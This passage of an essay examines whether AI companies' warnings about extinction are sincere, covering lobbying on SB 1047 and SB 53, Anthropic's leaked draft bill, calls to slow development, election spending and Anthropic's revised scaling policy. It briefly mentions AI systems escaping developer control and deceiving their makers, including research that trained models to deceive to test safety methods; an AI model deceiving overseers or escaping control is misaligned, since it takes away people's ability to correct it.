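In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, and that the rules should not stop the work of small companies and open-source developers. A month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied officials in Brussels to weaken the European Union's AI Act, which reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

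California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and answer in court for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's firm, Ng and LeCun. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue before any catastrophe had happened, and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

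SB 1047 put most of its costs on the largest companies, and most of them opposed it. This is evidence against the theory that they talk about extinction to bring strict regulation on themselves. It is weaker evidence against the theory that they want a federal licence they can help design rather than a state law that exposes them to lawsuits.

A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted similar federal or European arrangements. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says his company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. The White House's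 hostility makes the danger believable, but the financial cost to Anthropic was probably small because it already published most of what the law required.

OpenAI has supported regulation in general but resisted particular rules that would bind it, as many regulated companies do. This is evidence against the idea that the company stirs up fear in order to be regulated. But it also suggests that concern about extinction has had limited influence on what the company's lobbyists ask for.

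### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's own requests for regulation became harder to defend in October 2026. In June, Amodei had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay comparing the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic published a policy framework with the essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the framework's main demands, including a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning them.

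On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The 37-page draft does not name the company, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. But a spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

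The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and adds a $500 million revenue test. Outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

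The angriest critics were people who share Anthropic's fears. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators, who can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, which is very close to the shopping around that Anthropic's June framework had set out to prevent. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm to the developer from blocking a model, but not the harm to the public from allowing it.

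Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, including those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. State laws on child safety and civil rights would survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an early version of the FRONTIER Act would do something similar for three years, and Hashim says the July version treats state laws similarly. But Anthropic's draft would go further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. According to Calvin, dangerous models would probably become harder to block. A revised FRONTIER Act, which Transformer described in December, would leave stronger state laws in force.

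Hashim also finds improvements on FRONTIER, such as rules on company security and the automation of AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

The draft is good evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests influence its lobbying. But Andreessen and Sacks described a form of capture in which a company exaggerates a danger to obtain strict laws, whereas Anthropic was asking for a law that would be hard to enforce against it. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's explanation that the company fears the government having power over it more than it fears the government lacking power over everyone. Stigler's theory covers this too, since an industry can benefit from weak rules as well as from rules that keep competitors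 out. But a company doesn't need to frighten anyone to get weak rules, so this form of capture gives little reason to think the danger is invented.

### The call to slow down

The draft was last edited on 29 September, about two weeks after Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, summarises Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). All frontier companies would admit outside evaluators, AI companies in democracies would commit to common rules, and the United States would coordinate with China.

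Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. He objects that every proposal suits Anthropic, which was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that the company would make its own testing practices the standard for everyone. He is most persuasive on the evaluators, who would have desks inside the companies. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government forces them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the employees around them, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the companies' funders pay them well, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

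Other writers suggested that AI companies could benefit from the slowdown itself. Reed Albergotti, in Semafor's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch". The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), argued that the proposal might be sincere and still help the leading companies by giving them time to deal with problems that rapid progress had left behind.

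A company that slows development alone to save money may lose its place, but if all its rivals slow down too, each saves money and keeps its position. Companies worried about safety face the same problem, since slowing alone would let a less careful company take the lead. So when executives ask their competitors to slow down, an outsider can't tell whether they are worried about money or safety.

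On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, not just that several executives approved of the same essay. If they can, good intentions may not be a defence under American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

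Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, meets part of Karpf's objection. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he now wanted Congress to require testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. He also wanted a law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among the essay's principles. Critics had found licensed evaluators and a wider power to block models missing from the leaked draft, among other things. Amodei's position is better judged by whether Anthropic's lobbyists now press for these two measures than by the essay.

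The effect of the slowdown on business is unclear. Soon after the first essay, Julia Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges had unsettled some of the companies' customers. On the day of the second essay, which also announced the six-week training delay, Anthropic's shares kept their early gain and closed up 15.9%. The rumours about encryption make that rise hard to interpret, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

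### What the opponents of regulation would lose

Opponents of regulation have interests as large as those of the companies they accuse. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) notes that Nvidia became the world's most valuable company by making the chips that AI requires. A law that slowed the training of large models would reduce demand for those chips, and limits on exports to China cost Nvidia sales. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei supports the export limits, which also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so each man's position suited his company.

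Venture capital firms own stakes in many young companies, the kind that a $10 million cost could ruin. So when Andreessen complains that regulation protects incumbents, he is accurately describing a threat to his own investments. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and he worked for the White House under ethics waivers because of his technology holdings. If Amodei's shareholding is a reason to examine his argument more closely, then Andreessen's and Sacks's investments are a reason to examine theirs.

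Developers of open models have a more specific reason to resist regulation. Once they have published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, they cannot recall the copies, so a law that lets a court suspend a model is much harder for them to obey. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain if this free competition disappeared. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open models limit what the closed laboratories can charge even if few customers switch to them, which supports Ng's claim that large companies have a motive to want open models restricted. Anyone whose business depends on open models also has a motive to call them safe. Meta released one closed and one open model within days of each other in October 2026, so it now has both motives.

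LeCun worked for Meta when he made his accusation in 2023, and Meta was then giving its best models away. His current company, AMI Labs, is probably too small to be subject to the main duties in New York's law. He has a larger commercial interest in his view that language models are a dead end, because AMI Labs is developing an alternative and investors who accept that view have a reason to fund it. The view also makes language models sound less dangerous. He was dismissing fears of AI takeover years before he founded the company, so, as with the early warnings of Musk and Altman, this motive came after the opinion, though not all of his motives did.

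### Election spending in 2026

Both sides also tried to influence who would write the laws, mainly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A figure of $250 million also circulated, but it includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

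| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, $40 million to an associated non-profit |
| Spending on Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

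Anthropic gave the network $20 million in February and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to elections. The gifts can still help the network's campaigns, because spending them on its other work leaves more of its other donors' money free for campaigns.

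Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and both networks spent more on his Democratic primary in June than on any other contest that year. He lost despite having more money behind him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim that voters had endorsed its position. Four months later the public learned that Anthropic, the best-known backer of the network that had supported Bores, was promoting a bill that would override much of the RAISE Act.

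Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

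It is hard to say which side spent more overall, because the counts include different things. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, found that AI companies, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to political groups. That total combines donations from Anthropic and from OpenAI's leaders, who supported opposite policies, and some of the money went unspent or to groups that do not only fight elections. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported in October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million, which probably overlaps with the super PAC figures. In the race where the two networks fought hardest, the safety side spent nearly twice as much as the other.

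Some donors had no obvious commercial reason to give. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he had started donating because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten candidates into silence. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the largest donors among OpenAI's staff had gone against the company's president, Greg Brockman, by giving hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups supporting him. If light regulation is good for OpenAI, those employees were paying to make their company less profitable. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside the company.

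### Would capture show that the danger is unreal?

Bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws whether or not alcohol was harmful. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the gases destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them while developing substitutes that the limits would make valuable. The ozone layer was thinning even though DuPont stood to gain from the limits. If AI companies use fear of extinction to their own advantage, legislators can learn something about the companies from that, but very little about whether AI could cause extinction.

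Capture matters more for deciding what to do. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, D the damage it would cause, r the fraction of the risk that a law would remove, and C the law's cost to everyone else. Ignoring other benefits, the law is worth having if

r × p × D > C

Industry influence can reduce r by exempting the most dangerous activities, and increase C by protecting large companies from competition. It does not change p unless the law itself makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose p is 5% and D is 10,000 in some unit of harm. A well-designed law that removes a fifth of the risk prevents an expected loss of 100. If lobbying weakens the law so that it removes only a fiftieth of the risk, it prevents an expected loss of 10. If the law's cost is 30, it is worth passing in the first case but not in the second, even though AI is equally dangerous in both.

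Advocates have argued about this among themselves. In the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), Maxwell Tabarrok says that companies can take a longer view than politicians. A farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, because exhausting it would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worries that strict regulation could raise p by itself leading to catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or through officials who are worse than companies at making AI safe.

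Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, replies in the same discussion that he had come to see regulatory capture as the most likely outcome, and that his disillusionment was part of why he left the company. He expected a selective pause that would spare the large corporations that most needed to stop. This expectation did not make him less afraid of AI. He thought the appeal of calling for a general pause was that companies would find it harder to turn to their advantage than a more complicated proposal, although he considered some of the complicated proposals better and more politically realistic.

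## Do the people who warn act as if they believe it?

Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle very capable AI responsibly. Altman, Amodei and Musk have also said that AI could end humanity, and they run companies that build it. Listeners often treat conduct like this as a better guide to belief than speeches, because speaking requires little sacrifice. Conduct may be a less reliable guide if people are rewarded for looking worried.

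A costly signal is an action that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not make the sacrifice it requires. Let c be the size of the sacrifice, R the reward for appearing sincere, and V the value a sincere person places on reducing the danger.

A sincere person makes the sacrifice if c < R + V

An insincere person makes it if c < R

A sacrifice is evidence of sincere belief only if it outweighs the reputation it earns. Suppose that delaying a new model costs a company $500 million. If the delay brings in $600 million through easier hiring and customer loyalty, even a company that cared nothing for safety would delay. If it brings in only $100 million and the company still delays, the company must value the extra safety at more than $400 million. An obscure employee who resigns usually gains much less reputation than a famous company does, so a smaller sacrifice can be stronger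 evidence.

### Musk and Altman

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. About two weeks earlier, he had registered a new AI company, xAI. When he launched it in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. xAI did not break the letter's terms, because it had nothing as powerful as GPT-4 during those six months. But a pause would have given xAI time to catch up with the leading laboratories, so Musk gave up little by signing and might have benefited.

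Musk also argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer than those of his rivals. If he joined the race to make it safer, xAI should be one of the safer companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for safety and moved it from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is a campaigning group, but Musk signed its letter.

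Altman's best-known claim to be disinterested came on 16 May 2023, when a senator asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he had no equity in it. Critics later disputed this because he had an indirect stake through a fund of Y Combinator, which he used to run. Altman has since said that this stake was tiny, that he once had some more through another firm's fund, and that the amount was insignificant to him. That is probably true given his wealth, and the stake hardly changes his incentives. But he was testifying to Congress and could easily have given a fuller answer. He also had interests that the question did not cover, including the power that comes with running OpenAI and a large holding in Reddit, which later did business with OpenAI.

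OpenAI's treatment of its safety researchers is better evidence of Altman's priorities. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI much more capable than people. Within a year both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised computing power. The broken promise suggests that fear of the danger had limited influence over OpenAI's budget, even if the fear was real.

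Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow down, as Karpf notes. Their approval cost them nothing.

### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei can point to more evidence that he acts on his warnings. Several former employees told Nolan that he and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their resignation on principle also produced a company worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market.

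In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at Anthropic's expense. He was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode, a critic of the company's leaked draft bill. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a few partners that defend against such attacks had access. Amodei thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He also said that Anthropic blocks questions about biology so strictly that biologists joke about it and rivals use it as a selling point. His list also included the company's refusal to sell to companies based in China and its recent gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

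Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of the decisions. Any company with a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers would have had legal and security reasons to hold it back.

The dispute with the Pentagon was riskier. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. The refusal also won admirers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that. The episode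 is good evidence that Amodei will risk money for a principle, but only indirect evidence that he fears extinction, because the dispute was about surveillance and weapons.

The training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 is more directly relevant. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to make the model harder to steal and better aligned, meaning more reliable in doing what people intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

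Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. The share price rose on the day of the announcement, so Anthropic's reputation may also have benefited greatly. The delay would be stronger evidence if Anthropic extended it, which Nolan reports it may do if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. She also reports that Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and that Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

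Some advocates think even the longer wait would be far too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

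### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that recursive self-improvement could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. Amodei had signed the same organisation's warning of extinction in 2023.

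The signatories have very little in common. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, Gary Marcus, Huw Price, MIRI president Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible under the name Beff Jezos. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, as saying that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

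This variety makes a shared bias less likely, but it also makes it harder to know what the signers agree on. Verdon, for example, presumably does not object to a race. Some signers also have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, for a symbolic salary of one dollar. Most of the rest, including several winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, have no special knowledge of how Anthropic behaves. The draft bill, the prospectus and the company's pledges are all public, so readers don't have to rely on the signers' word. The bill and the prospectus support much of what the signers say about lobbying and self-improvement.

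### Which pledges changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with version 3.0. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research group.

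| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more capable model | Pause, with an exception if rivals went ahead | No general promise to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop government hackers | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must make a written case that it has made the risks acceptable | Threshold removed |
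| Protections already in use | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Mainly about individual models | Also an assessment of overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

The old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, it could do so whenever a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have had to press the US government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself. Staff had helped create that impression. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the first version of the policy, published an essay called *RSPs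 are pauses done right*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. Neither condition holds in a close race against careless rivals, the situation Amodei says he fears. The company also acknowledged that the problem it described had "not yet arisen", so it gave up its earlier promise before anyone had tested it.

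The timing of another change looks worse, because Anthropic dropped a requirement just as the requirement was about to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model could not yet fully do a junior researcher's job, but that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that ability. Two weeks later the company removed the threshold based on that ability. It had published a report on the model's risks anyway, and the new assessments of overall risk may cover some of the same ground.

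Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but then warmed to it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that its models had reached a dangerous level. But they see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act.

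The signatories are therefore right that Anthropic weakened its pledges. "Quietly" is less fair, since the company announced the new policy and Karnofsky defended it at length the same day. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, who sees the change as only dropping a "veneer of safety". She thinks the company had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the harm its chatbot could do now.

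### The race to the top

Amodei answers most of these charges with a strategy he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build it, so a careful company can reduce the danger from everyone's AI, not only its own. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals copy those practices to avoid losing staff. Its public reports on risk help society supervise the whole industry. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

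He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He accepts that there is "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but its record supports the strategy as a whole. He thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the benefits are so great. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

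The strategy has had some success. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted policies like Anthropic's, and those policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments, though it still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

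Calvin's list of nine complaints shows how much of Anthropic's conduct the strategy can excuse. It includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the deals and the research spending were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, but he agreed that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including that comment. In his November essay he says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could fall back somewhat without abandoning the strategy.

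Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy also makes its sacrifices harder to interpret. The strategy works because responsible behaviour brings talent and customers. The better it works, the more an insincere company would gain by imitating it, and the weaker each sacrifice is as evidence of Amodei's beliefs.

### Hypocrisy, rationalisation or a consistent bet

A person who builds a technology they say could end the world may be a hypocrite who does not believe the warning. They may believe it but have rationalised a profitable exception for themselves. Or they may be acting consistently with the warning, betting that others would build the technology anyway and do it worse.

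The bet can make sense. Let s be the chance that the careful company, if it takes part, builds the AI that matters most. Let r be the chance that this AI causes a catastrophe, and q the chance if somebody else builds it. By joining the race the company also speeds it up, which adds a risk a for everyone. Taking part lowers the overall risk if

s × (q − r) > a

With s at 30%, q at 20% and r at 10%, taking part reduces risk by 3 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the faster race adds less than that. If rivals also copy the company's methods and their risk falls by 2 points, the benefit rises by 1.4 points (0.7 × 2) to 4.4 points.

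Nobody can measure these quantities, and a founder gets rich by guessing that a is small and that r is lower than q. Others can reason the same way. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of Google's DeepMind, Anthropic out of distrust of OpenAI, and xAI after Musk fell out with OpenAI. These companies cannot all be the most careful, and each one added another competitor to the race.

Private records can expose a hypocrite, because someone who doesn't believe a warning has no reason to repeat it in private. Amodei's records mostly suggest sincerity, since he was already arguing about safety inside OpenAI in 2017. But such records can't expose a rationaliser, who believes the warning in private too. A better sign of rationalisation is that the company changes its conditions for stopping whenever it gets near them. A consistent bettor would announce in advance what would make them stop, support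 laws that bind their own company, let outsiders check its work, and describe the danger plainly even when that is awkward.

Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) focuses on the last of these in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one could do it more safely than others, but he thinks anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Soares says, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to an answer when he called the chance that things go wrong "not all that high". Amodei has elsewhere put that chance at 10% to 25%.

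Anthropic's record is mixed. The February policy, the leaked bill and the evasive answer look like rationalisation, and "we would stop" means little unless Amodei says what finding would make him do it. The training delay and the decision to let in outside evaluators fit a consistent bet better. In September Amodei wrote that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, so the extra time would have been of little use. The argument is reasonable, but it led him to favour a slowdown only once his company was ahead. Hypocrisy is the least likely explanation of his conduct, and the evidence so far does not show whether he is rationalising or making a consistent bet. The case that Musk is making a consistent bet is much weaker, because by the institute's grades his company is less careful than the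 rivals it was supposed to improve on.

### People who gave something up

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The financial sacrifice was modest, since he was 75 and said that his age was also a reason to leave. But he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, a damaging admission for a famous scientist, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, which somebody with a grudge would probably have left out.

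Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is the clearest costly signal in the dispute. OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers promising never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back the shares he had already earned if he refused. He refused, although the shares were worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the clause, OpenAI dropped it, and Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Kokotajlo kept the shares, but he had expected to lose them when he refused. Few people outside the field knew his name then, so he could not count on fame to make up for the loss.

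Such clauses also limit what the public hears, because the people who sign them stay silent. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's post alleging that some of Anthropic's earlier agreements contained explicit gag clauses, and that a co-founder misrepresented them as merely ambiguous.

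Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is harder to assess. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for only about three years in all, so he had seen less than a veteran would have. His main accusation, that the companies are gambling with people's lives, is a judgement about risk, and outsiders cannot check it as they could check a claim that somebody had falsified a test. Quitting also brought him news coverage around the world, and he spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Someone who wanted a public career might have given up a salary for that attention.

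None of this shows that Coxon was insincere. Confidentiality may limit what he can reveal, and he gave up a well-paid job two months before the company went public, though how much that cost him is unknown. His former employer is also an unreliable source on his reasons. Amodei told Cooper that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, but Soares reports that Coxon disowned this account almost immediately.

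### Should worried employees leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is that careful people make a reckless project faster and more respectable, because their names attract recruits and their presence reassures legislators. People who work for years with colleagues who hold valuable shares may also come to think like them.

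Hubinger takes the danger as seriously as many who have left. He puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he thinks current models pose little risk. He remains at Anthropic as head of alignment science, where his researchers have trained models to deceive to see whether the usual safety methods would remove the deception. Staying helps his work because research on the newest models is much easier inside a company that has them. If he left, someone less worried might also take his job.

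Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about AI systems that seek power or deceive their makers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and says no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined anyway because he thought his work there could do some good. He published his fears years before Anthropic paid him, so his salary there cannot have caused them, but it could influence his judgement that working there is acceptable.

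Leaving and staying both affect what outsiders can learn. Employees who leave can speak more freely because they have less to lose, but they gradually lose touch with what the companies are building. If many worried employees follow Bengio's advice and leave, those who remain will be the less worried ones, and a later survey of company staff will look reassuring even if the danger has not changed. Leike took a middle course by leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. His departure was strong evidence of what he thought of OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone should build the technology.

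### Sincere people can be wrong

In the earlier fictitious example, a neutral speaker's warning changed a listener's belief much more than a warning from an equally well-informed speaker who gained by it. Proof of sincerity could at most give the self-interested speaker's warning the same weight as the neutral speaker's, and only if the self-interested speaker judged evidence as well as the neutral one did. If a person would be sincerely alarmed whatever the facts were, their alarm is no evidence of danger, however much they sacrifice.

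Sincerity does not show that a warning is true. Otto Rössler appears to have been sincere in his warnings about the Large Hadron Collider, but he was wrong. A true warning would still be true if a hypocrite repeated it for money. Hinton and LeCun both seem to mean what they say about extinction, but they contradict each other, so they cannot both be right.

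## Who pays for the research and campaigning, and does the money steer it?

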